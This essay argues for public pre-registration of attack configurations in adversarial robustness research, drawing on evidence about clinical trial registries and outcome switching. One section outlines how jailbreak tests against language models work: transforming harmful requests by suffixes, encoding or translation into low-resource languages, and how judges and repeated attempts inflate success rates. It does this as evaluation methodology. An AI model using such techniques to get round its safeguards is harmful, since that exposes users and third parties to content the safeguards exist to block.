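# Pre-registering attack configurations in adversarial robustness research: lessons from clinical trial registries

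## Robustness tests, trial registries and the proposal to join them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or safe outputs when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. The result depends on the model and on which attacks they ran, how much effort they allowed each one, how large a change to the input they permitted and what they counted as a success. The team that built the defence or attack under test usually makes these choices, and readers rarely know what it had planned before it saw any results.

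Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials and responded by creating public registries, where investigators state what they will measure before they enrol the first patient. A registry for robustness research would apply the same remedy.

### Testing an image classifier

An image classifier can sort small colour photographs into ten categories such as ship, frog and truck. The usual dataset for this task, CIFAR-10, contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. Suppose the model correctly labels a picture of a ship, and an attacker then changes each colour value by at most 8. A person still sees the ship, perhaps with a little grain. If the model now outputs "frog", the attacker has found an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to make a machine-learning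 system err.

The limit of 8 steps, written 8/255 because researchers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, belongs to the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker in the example wants any wrong label; a "targeted" attacker would insist on "frog". A white-box attacker knows the model completely, parameters included, while a black-box attacker can typically only send it inputs and look at the answers. What the attacker may do is, for images, mostly a matter of distance. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the attack counts only when

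‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ‖·‖ₚ is the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single colour value, so all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by up to ε at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These limits set different tests, because a picture in which every value changes by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

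Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute that exactly for a model of realistic size; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. A common attack, projected gradient descent, uses the model's gradients to find the small change that would most increase its error, takes a step in that direction, moves the input back inside the permitted limit if the step has left it, and repeats. When an attack fails, a better one might still find an adversarial example. The measured figure is thus an upper bound on the true one, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats the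 warning for tests at a single fixed ε, where a failed attack can be mistaken for a strong defence.

The attack budget is how much the attacker may search for a damaging change to the picture, measured in steps, restarts from new random points, queries to the model, or computing hours. The search must stay within a separate perturbation limit, which restricts how much the attacker may change the picture.

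Since no single attack works best on every model, researchers combine several into an attack suite. The de facto standard is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the 8/255 perturbation limit. Their mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The most robust model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

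Many papers add attacks of their own choosing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical. Besides AutoAttack, it reports results for a single-step attack, projected gradient descent with 20 and with 100 steps, and a fourth attack with 30 steps. The default perturbation limit is 8/255, and the step size is one tenth of that. The paper also reports a combined score, which counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both unaltered and under all of these four additional attacks. These details are all part of the attack configuration, as are the threat model, the choice of test pictures and the success criterion.

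A static attack is one that researchers fix without reference to the defence they are testing. Carlini and colleagues consider tests that use only static attacks to be of very limited use. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or optimises against the particular defence.

Papers that propose attacks usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of targets on which the attack meets the stated success criterion. For images, this rate too holds only for a given ε, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) stresses that an attack can do well at one limit and poorly at another. Papers also differ on whether the denominator includes pictures that the model misclassified before the attack. For the best model in Bunzel's count, the same data give a success rate of about 19.6% if only pictures the model originally classified correctly are included, and 24.7%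 if all pictures are included and every one the model gets wrong after the attack counts as a success.

### Testing a language model

Attacks on language models are texts. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer anyway. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of a jailbreak test in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests and transforms each one, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text. A judge then decides whether the model's response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. These tests generally have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, so their results depend mostly on the budget and the judge.

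The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored whether the response was a refusal, and how specific and convincing it was, counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful help.

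The budget enters through repetition. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

so an attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 1% success rate with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of responses allowed to two of their attacks, and the number of separate searches that one of them ran. The attack that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50.

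The samples are small, and the experiment cannot establish which judge was right. It does show that two teams could test the same attack on the same model and publish almost opposite findings, each using a criterion that sounds defensible. Using a language model as the judge does not settle the matter either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited such judges against human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests.

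### What a trial registry records

BioMed Central, a publisher of medical journals, uses the World Health Organization's definition of a clinical trial: a study that assigns people to one or more health-related interventions to evaluate the effects on their health. It tells investigators to register a trial before they enrol the first patient, which is called prospective registration. Registration is retrospective if it happens after the trial has begun or ended.

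The World Health Organization (WHO) lists 24 items that a complete registry entry must contain. They include the sponsor and funders, the treatments compared, the criteria for admitting participants, the planned number of participants, the date of first enrolment and the outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measure of the treatment's effect, and WHO advises that most trials have only one. Secondary outcomes are measures of lesser interest, or the primary measure taken at other times. The entry must name each outcome and state how and when it will be measured. WHO gives the example of depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after treatment ends.

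The precision matters because every element left open gives the investigators a choice later. If the entry read only "depression", they could measure it on several scales at several times and report the most favourable combination. Reporting outcomes other than the planned ones without saying so is called outcome switching. A dated public entry lets readers compare the article with the original plan. The protocol guideline SPIRIT reproduces one such entry as a model, NCT01143272, registered on 11 June 2010. National and regional registries pass their entries on to a common WHO platform. PAHO (2024), the health agency for the Americas, explains that the rule of registration before enrolment covers all trials, including those that test neither a drug nor a device.

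Chouldechova and colleagues directly compare robustness tests to clinical trials. No medical reader would accept a comparison between two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on the old one, yet researchers often compare attack success rates that are mismatched in the same way, for example because they are based on different numbers of attempts. They propose clearer definitions and valid measurement, to which a registry would add a record of when each definition was set.

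### The proposal and its premises

Under the proposal, researchers would deposit their attack configuration in a public, time-stamped registry before evaluating the model, and conferences and journals would require the deposit for publication. Researchers could still change the registered plan by filing a dated amendment that explains the change. The equivalent of outcome switching would be reporting a different attack suite, budget, limit, set of test inputs or judge from the planned one without disclosing the change.

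Several authors have suggested something similar for AI evaluations in general. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a step-by-step protocol that includes pre-registration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration in its reporting framework but leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recalls that medicine came to require pre-registered trials after disasters such as thalidomide, and argues that AI safety evaluation should formalise its methods before a failure forces it to. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, instead addresses researchers' tendency to write up only positive results.

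No registry for the attack configurations of robustness papers appears to exist. The nearest precedent is RobustML, a website that collects the robustness claims of published defences and outsiders' attempts to break them. It does not record plans made in advance, and Croce and colleagues observe that outsiders submit evaluations too rarely to keep it current. Evaluators can pre-register without a registry. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

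The case for a compulsory registry rests on five premises:

1. Authors can change the attack configuration after they have seen results.
2. Such changes make the published result look better than the planned test would have.
3. A public plan made in advance deters these changes or exposes them.
4. Authors can fix the plan in advance without weakening the test.
5. Outsiders can check that the plan came before the results and that the authors kept to it.

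Experience in medicine bears mainly on deterrence and exposure, and even there only by analogy. The rest needs evidence from robustness research itself.

Researchers can still change an evaluation when they use a standard suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which it considered too weak to matter, and tested on a fixed quarter of the images. Its accuracy figures came out slightly higher than the leaderboard's, by about 0.5%. The paper disclosed both changes and applied them to the baseline models too, so this was not outcome switching. It is much harder to find out whether undisclosed changes are frequent and whether they are larger. Incentives also differ, since a team with a new defence gains from weak attacks and a team with a new attack gains from a generous budget and a lenient judge.

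A registered plan can expose deviations only if somebody compares it with the published paper. *RegCheck* (2026) cites a 2013 survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at the registry information for a trial in the previous two years. Registering a plan might still discipline researchers even if nobody reads it.

The analogy with medicine is weakest when it comes to fixing the plan in advance. A depression score at week 18 remains a sensible measure whatever happens in week 3. But a good attacker uses each failed attack to build a better one, so a rule that froze the attack suite at registration would exclude the improvements that Carlini and colleagues demand.

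A more practical doubt is whether anyone can show that registration came before the experiment. Enrolling the first patient in a trial involves a clinic and an ethics committee, and it leaves records outside the investigators' control. But researchers can attack a saved model on their own machines. They could try ten configurations overnight, register the one that made their method look best and run it again the next morning, which is a form of what Carro and colleagues call covert "post-registration".

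## Outcome switching in clinical trials: definition and frequency

To detect outcome switching, a reader needs to compare the published article with the plan that the investigators recorded before the trial began, in a registry entry or a public protocol (the full written plan of the trial).

One such pair of texts comes from a trial of focused ultrasound for tremor, a procedure that destroys a small part of the thalamus, deep in the brain. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a meta-analysis in BMJ Open, reproduces both. The registry listed the severity of complications at the time of the procedure as the primary outcome, and tremor, rated on a clinical scale over about 12 months, as a secondary outcome. The article's primary outcome measured efficacy instead of safety. It was the change in a hand-tremor score after 3 months, calculated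 from parts of the same scale.

The investigators had omitted the registered primary outcome, promoted a secondary one in its place and changed the time of measurement. The classification in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) includes two further forms: adding a primary outcome missing from the registry entry, and demoting the registered primary outcome to a secondary one. These five discrepancies amount to outcome switching only if the investigators do not disclose them in the article.

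### Amendments, vague plans and missing trials

Investigators often change their planned outcomes for good reasons. Too few patients may have the event the investigators meant to count, or an ethics committee may ask for a different measure. Under CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, such changes are allowed, but authors should report them in the article, with reasons. A change reported this way is a disclosed amendment. Updating the registry entry is not enough, because most readers see only the article. Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching*, calls it bad practice to update the entry without declaring the change in the publication.

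A registration can also be so vague that nobody can tell whether the investigators followed it. Goldacre, a physician who led an audit of trial reports, describes a trial whose registered primary outcome was "glycaemic control" (control of blood sugar). The article reported two primary outcomes, fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, and both results were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. HbA1c, which Goldacre considers the most credible reading of the registered term, appeared as a secondary outcome and was not significant. The journal's editors replied that the investigators had simply interpreted the term differently.

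If an outcome is loosely defined, researchers can choose among very different results. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 if they do not differ, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect, ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.89. A registry entry that listed the outcome only as "bleeding" would have been consistent with all eight definitions.

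Counts of outcome switching leave out trials that investigators never publish, because there is no article to compare with the plan. The whole result of such a trial is missing from the literature, which researchers call publication bias.

### Why an undisclosed choice misleads

By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. Suppose that a treatment does nothing and the investigators measure ten independent outcomes. Each has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance that at least one is significant is

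1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

This formula gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. If the investigators present the one significant outcome as the planned one, readers will think chance produces such a result one time in twenty.

Half of these false positives would suggest that the treatment does harm. The chance of at least one false positive in the treatment's favour is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, which is nine times the 2.5% for a single planned outcome. Correlation between outcomes usually lowers these figures, and real outcomes tend to be correlated because a patient who does well on one scale often does well on another. Ten outcomes is a realistic number, since the trials in Goldacre's audit had planned an average of 12 secondary outcomes each.

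A reader who knew about all ten outcomes could correct for them, for instance by accepting only p-values below 0.5%, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. Undisclosed switching hides the number of outcomes the investigators could choose from, so the reader cannot make this correction.

### How often plans and articles differ

The BMJ Open meta-analysis covered 89 articles that compared study plans with publications, nearly all of them on medical research, from a search that ran to December 2019. Seventy of the articles checked primary outcomes, in 6,314 studies altogether. The pooled 95% confidence interval for the share of studies with at least one primary outcome discrepancy was 29% to 37%. For secondary outcomes, the interval was 50% to 75%, based on 22 articles.

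The first of these ranges is narrow because it describes an average. Results varied widely between articles, and the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the result of another similar article, runs from 10% to 68%. The meta-analysis tested six possible explanations for this variation, including discipline and year of publication, and none accounted for it.

The frequency a team reports can depend on what it counts as a change. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026) found changes in 51 of 54 trials, but its count included clarifications of an outcome's definition. High-impact changes to a primary outcome occurred in 26 trials. Differing definitions are unlikely to be the main reason the figures disagree, however, because the meta-analysis found similarly large disagreement for narrowly defined forms of switching, such as promotion or omission.

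Investigators seldom disclosed what they had changed. Among studies with an outcome discrepancy, only 4% to 19% disclosed one, according to the 21 articles with usable data. It is tempting to combine this with the first estimate and conclude that nearly a third of trials switch their primary outcome. The meta-analysis had set out to measure exactly that, undisclosed changes to prospective plans, and could not do so:

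- 57 of the 89 articles did not report how many studies had disclosed their discrepancies.
- Of the 80 articles with data on outcome discrepancies, 51 did not clearly separate prospective from retrospective registration.
- 35 of the 89 did not state which version of the registry entry they had used.

The version of a registry entry matters because investigators can edit the entry during the trial. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry versions of 122 trials, and 9 between the last version and the article. Anyone who consulted only the latest entry would have missed most of the changes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) covers 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 23% of them, the primary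 outcome changed within the registry after the start date, though most of these changes were minor. The study also compared 292 of the trials with their publications and found a discrepancy in 41%.

Individual studies report rates close to the pooled estimate. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared 147 adequately registered trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology with their published articles and found primary outcome discrepancies in 46 (31%). *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2015 in any field of medicine. Of the 389 with a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended, 130 had changed it (33%). *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials (27%).

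The table gives the share of trials with each form of discrepancy. One trial can show several forms.

| Source | Any | Omitted | Added | Demoted | Promoted | Timing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (95% confidence intervals) | 29–37% | 6–12% | 7–11% | 6–10% | 4–6% | 6–16% |
| Mathieu and colleagues, as tabulated by Jones and colleagues | 31% | 10% | 15% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
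| Chen and colleagues | 33% | 17% | 10% | 2% | 0.3% | 4% |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | 27% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

The overall rates of outcome switching vary less between studies than the types of switching do. In the gastroenterology trials, the most common change was to the time of measurement, which a check that compared only outcome names would have missed.

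Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, come closer to counting undisclosed changes. Of the 212 drug trials that identified a primary outcome in both the registry and the report, 104 (49%) had a discrepancy between the two. One trial, for example, registered the change in patients' clinical status at day 7 but reported the change at day 15. Only 16 of the 104 reports disclosed the change, so 88 of the 212 trials (42%) had an undisclosed one. This figure still covers some trials without a prospective plan, since only 140 of the 251 trials in the full sample had registered before recruitment began.

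Kapp and colleagues suggest that investigators may have needed to revise their plans as knowledge of a new disease grew. That could explain the changes, but it hardly explains why investigators failed to mention them. Peer review did not help much. In the 69 trials where they could compare a preprint with the later journal article, the switching was the same in both, and only one article added a justification.

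The review by Prieto and colleagues includes two further estimates that differ widely. A 2025 study reported suspected outcome reporting bias, meaning that the results influenced which outcomes the investigators reported, in 138 of 287 trials (48%). In a review of 600 trials, the reviewers found a registry record or protocol for only 123, and judged 110 of those to be free of such bias in the primary outcome. Trials with accessible plans may be better run than the rest.

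### Whether the changes favour significant results

In the BMJ Open meta-analysis, 49% to 66% of the outcome discrepancies assessed in earlier articles favoured statistically significant results. Mathieu and colleagues found a higher share, 19 of 23, but could assess only half of their 46 discrepant trials. Assessment requires the result for the original outcome, which investigators often do not publish when they drop that outcome. For this reason, Jones and colleagues think such figures probably understate the effect.

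These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often changes made for unrelated reasons would favour significance by chance. The meta-analysis also contains evidence against a bias towards significance, since studies with a discrepancy were no more likely to contain significant results than studies without one (the ratio was between 0.56 and 1.06), although only seven articles had the necessary data.

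Timing is more informative, because investigators can choose an outcome by its result only after they have some results. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) analysed 13,238 completed trials and found an association between changing the primary outcome after completion and reporting a significant primary outcome. Selective reporting would produce this association, but establishing motive would require knowing what the investigators had seen when they made the change and why they made it.

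Chen and colleagues also compared the size of the reported effects in the 338 trials for which they could calculate an odds ratio, with values below 1 favouring the treatment. Odds ratios were on average 16% lower in trials that had changed their primary outcome (ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), so these trials reported larger benefits. The difference remained after the team adjusted for funding, design and risk of bias, but it nearly vanished when they left out trials with more than two treatment groups (ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.11). Because the comparison is between different trials, it cannot show what each trial would have reported had its investigators kept to the plan. Some exaggeration is likely, but its size is uncertain.

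### The COMPare project

Most of this research counts discrepancies years after publication. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe trying to correct them as the articles appeared. They checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading journals: the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), JAMA, The Lancet, the BMJ and Annals of Internal Medicine. CONSORT listed all five as endorsing its guideline.

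For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began or, failing that, a registry entry from before that date. One researcher compared the outcomes listed there with those in the article, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague checked it again. This took between one and seven hours per trial. If the article openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. For every trial with undeclared discrepancies, the team sent the journal a letter for publication and posted its full assessment online.

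The team sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). This rate is far above the usual third because it includes secondary outcomes and undeclared additions. Thirteen trials (19%) left a planned primary outcome unreported. Overall, the articles correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, or 5.4 per trial.

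The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. NEJM and JAMA rejected all 31 they received. The Lancet printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Annals put all five of its letters online and printed two, and the BMJ put both of its online. Only the BMJ formally corrected outcome reporting, for one trial.

NEJM's deputy editor wrote, in an email that COMPare published, that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. NEJM also said it lacked space for all the secondary outcomes, although its articles included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes each. JAMA considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The Lancet's editors left the replies to the investigators and gave no view of their own.

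In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analyse the replies from 20 teams of investigators. One team argued that it had published its analysis plan before unblinding, when investigators learn which patients received which treatment. COMPare replied that outcomes count as pre-specified only if they date from before the trial started, and that authors must declare later changes. Investigators who have not seen results by treatment group cannot easily pick an outcome that favours the treatment, so a late but blinded change is less worrying than one made after unblinding. However, readers can take this into account only if the article reports the change.

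The editors of Annals made the most substantial objection. They wrote that pre-specified outcomes can be "suboptimal or wrong", and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Investigators might, for example, have planned to measure a biomarker when data on patients' actual health were available. The editors said they sometimes required authors to improve on the planned methods, and accused COMPare of assuming that any later change is bad science.

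Goldacre agreed that a change can be justified and pointed out that COMPare had never penalised a declared one. The team had followed the same rule in its own study, adding two outcomes at the end and saying so in the paper. The reply is convincing on this point, because the editors' reasons for changing an outcome were good but did not justify failing to tell the reader.

The editors had a stronger case when they complained that COMPare's coding was rigid. In a trial on neck pain, the registry entry listed measurements at 3, 6 and 12 months. A protocol published more than a year after the trial began, and two years before the main results, specified 12 months, and the article followed the protocol. COMPare's rule excluded a protocol published that late, so it marked the primary outcome as incorrectly reported. But this change gave the investigators much less room to pick a favourable result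 than one made after the analysis. The 87% figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of change, and COMPare did not assess whether a discrepancy altered a trial's conclusions.

In April 2016 Annals began to require authors to submit their protocols for publication alongside their trials, a change it said it had planned before the dispute. COMPare had intended to continue its monitoring but stopped because of the workload and the rejections. Language models may now be able to do much of that checking. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026) used them to compare registered outcomes with the results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The method detected 97% of outcome changes, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real, at an estimated cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial.

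## What mandatory registration changed in medicine

Journal editors and legislators wanted mandatory registration to bring more trials into public registries, make outcome switching visible and discourage it. Registration has become far more common since 2005, and anyone willing to spend a few hours can now find switched outcomes, as COMPare did. It is much harder to establish that investigators switch outcomes less than they used to, because before the registries existed there was seldom a public plan to compare an article with.

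### The mandates

The US government registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the international ISRCTN registry opened in 2000, several years before most investigators had to use them. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include NEJM, JAMA and The Lancet, announced that its journals would consider publishing a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register.

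*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted 13,153 registered trials at the start of that period and 22,714 at the end, a rise of 73%. The jump coincided with the deadline for mandatory registration, so it is hard to attribute to anything but that rule. Thousands of journals now claim to follow the rule, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*.

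Congress added a legal duty in 2007, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the details in a 2016 regulation. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, but not phase 1 trials (the earliest tests in people) or device feasibility studies. According to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, a law firm's guide, sponsors must generally submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when investigators take the last measurement of the primary outcome. The duty applies whether the results are good or bad and whether or not the product reaches the market.

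The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles, has the widest scope. It requires every study involving human subjects to be registered before the first subject joins, but it sets no penalty and relies on physicians, ethics committees and journals to apply it.

| Mandate | Main duty | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule (2005) | Register before enrolling the first patient | The editors of each journal | Refusal to publish |
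| US law (2007) and regulation (2016) | Register within 21 days of the first enrolment; submit results within a year of primary completion | The FDA | Fines of up to $10,000 a day |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Register before recruiting the first subject | No dedicated body | None of its own |

The editors' rule is stricter about timing than the law, which is mainly meant to stop trials with disappointing results from going unreported. None of these sanctions is aimed at articles that report different outcomes from those registered.

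### Late registration

Five leading psychiatry journals that had adopted the editors' rule often published trials that broke it. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015) identified 181 trials published in these journals between January 2009 and July 2013 that had started late enough for the rule to apply. It found registrations for 160 of them and none for the other 21. Investigators had registered 61 of the 160 (38%) only after the trial had begun. Seven of these registrations were less than a month late, which a slow registry could explain. Thirty were at least a year late, including two that were at least five years late.

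Only 60 of the 181 trials were registered prospectively with primary outcomes precise enough to check. In 17 of those, the article's primary outcomes differed from those in the current registry entry. In another 17, the article and entry agreed, but the investigators had altered the entry after the trial started, in one case after submitting the article. That left 26 trials (14% of the 181) with a prospective plan and no sign of changed primary outcomes.

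Industry-funded trials passed all these checks more often than publicly funded ones (37% against 10%). Scott and colleagues suggest that researchers on industry trials know the rules better. But companies also funded 12 of the 17 trials with altered entries, so familiarity with the registry did not keep investigators from changing their plans.

Editors knew about at least some of the violations. One editor indicated to the team that their journal had accepted improperly registered trials when its editors thought the investigators had valid reasons. The articles did not mention these decisions, so readers could not take them into account.

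Late registration was still common several years later. Jones, Adams and colleagues, in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, studied 419 trial manuscripts that 13 medical journals received between November 2018 and October 2019. Investigators had registered 251 of the trials (60%) before enrolment and 135 (32%) late, and had not registered the other 33 (8%). The journals accepted 47% of the prospectively registered trials, 36% of the late ones and 21% of the unregistered ones. The difference in acceptance rates between prospectively registered and late-registered trials was not statistically significant.

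These acceptance rates show that trials registered late could still be published, which weakens the editors' main sanction. An investigator who registers after seeing the data can choose an outcome with a favorable result and still have an entry to cite. The rates do not isolate the effect of registration on editors' decisions, because trials with a prospective plan may also have been better in other ways.

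### Enforcement by the FDA

To enforce the law, the FDA first sends the sponsor or researcher a Pre-Notice, giving them a chance to correct the problem voluntarily. If it then finds a violation, it can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance. Anyone who fails to act within 30 days of that notice may be fined up to $10,000 a day, which would come to $3.65 million over a year.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. These reminders rank below even a Pre-Notice. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA's internal analysis behind the campaign found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were highly likely to fall under the law.

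Formal action is very rare. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table listed eight notices, the first from April 2021, and no fines. By comparison, a single mailing covered 3,000 trials. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. In a letter to Duchesnay about a trial of a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents, the FDA wrote only of "potential noncompliance", which falls short of a formal finding.

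The law also took a long time to have any force. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* dates the law's effective start to trials due after January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs the website to track compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly.

Sponsors may fail to report for different reasons. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the mailing, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Two lawyers whom Al-Faruque interviewed thought that many sponsors and researchers did not know they had to report or forgot the deadline. A reminder may be enough for those who forgot, but a company hiding unfavourable results has little reason to fear a fine, because the FDA imposed none in the five years its table covers.

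### What reviewers do with a registered plan

Peer reviewers could compare a manuscript with its registry entry before publication, but only a third of those surveyed in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) had looked at the registry. Among those who had not, about a third said the manuscript gave no registration number, a third lacked time, and a quarter did not think the information useful. Thirteen had assumed that the journal had already checked.

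Respondents also disagreed about who should compare the manuscript with the registry, with about 31% naming the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer. Of those who had consulted the registry, 89% raised discrepancies in their comments, and 20% advised the editors not to accept the manuscript. Only 37.5% of the people invited gave usable answers, and the sample included reviewers for prominent journals, who may know more about registration than most. The true share of reviewers who check the registry could therefore be lower than a third.

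If inconvenience is the main obstacle, giving reviewers the registry information should help. The study of 419 manuscripts, a randomised trial called PRE-REPORT, tested this idea. All 13 journals began with their usual peer review, then switched one after another, in random order, to giving reviewers a sheet with the submitted trial's registration date, its enrolment date and the primary outcomes registered when enrolment began. The reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

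The sheet made no detectable difference. Under normal peer review, 40 of 105 accepted manuscripts (38%) had a primary outcome that matched a clear, prospectively registered one. With the sheet, 27 of 68 (40%) did. After adjustment for differences between journals and over time, the estimated effect was a decrease of 6 percentage points (90% confidence interval from a decrease of 27 points to an increase of 15). Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) conclude that the results do not support using the sheet in this form, though a modest benefit remains possible.

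Reviewers could not have repaired many of these failures. Of the 173 accepted trials, 56 were registered late or not at all, and reviewers could not give them a prospective plan after the fact. PRE-REPORT's measure also would not have counted it as an improvement if a reviewer persuaded authors to disclose a changed outcome, because the published outcome would still differ from the registered one. PRE-REPORT therefore shows that the information did not noticeably make published outcomes match the registered plans, but it leaves open whether reviewers can make deviations more transparent.

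The TARG Meta-Research Group tried a more demanding approach in *Discrepancy review* (2022), with reviewers whose only task was to compare the manuscript with its registration and recommend corrections. The group invited 18 journals, of which five agreed and two supplied 21 manuscripts, mostly on nicotine and tobacco.

The reviewers began with a checklist of 18 features, which took a median of 105 minutes to complete for a clinical trial. A shorter version with eight guiding questions reduced this to 28 minutes. The reviewers had made 59 comments on the 12 manuscripts that the journals eventually published. The authors fully addressed 31 of these comments and partly addressed 10. Most of the comments they ignored were on three papers.

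This was a feasibility study without a control group, so it cannot show how many corrections the authors would have made anyway. Its reviewers also often disagreed about how important a discrepancy was. The group proposed a randomised trial with 49 manuscripts in each arm, enough to detect a fall in primary outcome discrepancies from 33% to 10%, though the 10% was a guess.

Critics have even less influence after an article is published. JAMA told Goldacre and colleagues that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only noted discrepancies between an article and its registration.

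### Whether investigators switch less

The closest thing to a baseline from before the editors' rule is a pair of 2004 studies, cited by Mathieu and colleagues, that compared articles with the trials' original protocols. They found differences in primary outcomes in 40% and 62% of trials. The BMJ Open meta-analysis, which draws mostly on registry entries, put the figure at 29% to 37%. Switching may therefore have declined, but the trials came from different fields and countries, and a full protocol contains more details that an article could contradict than a short registry entry does.

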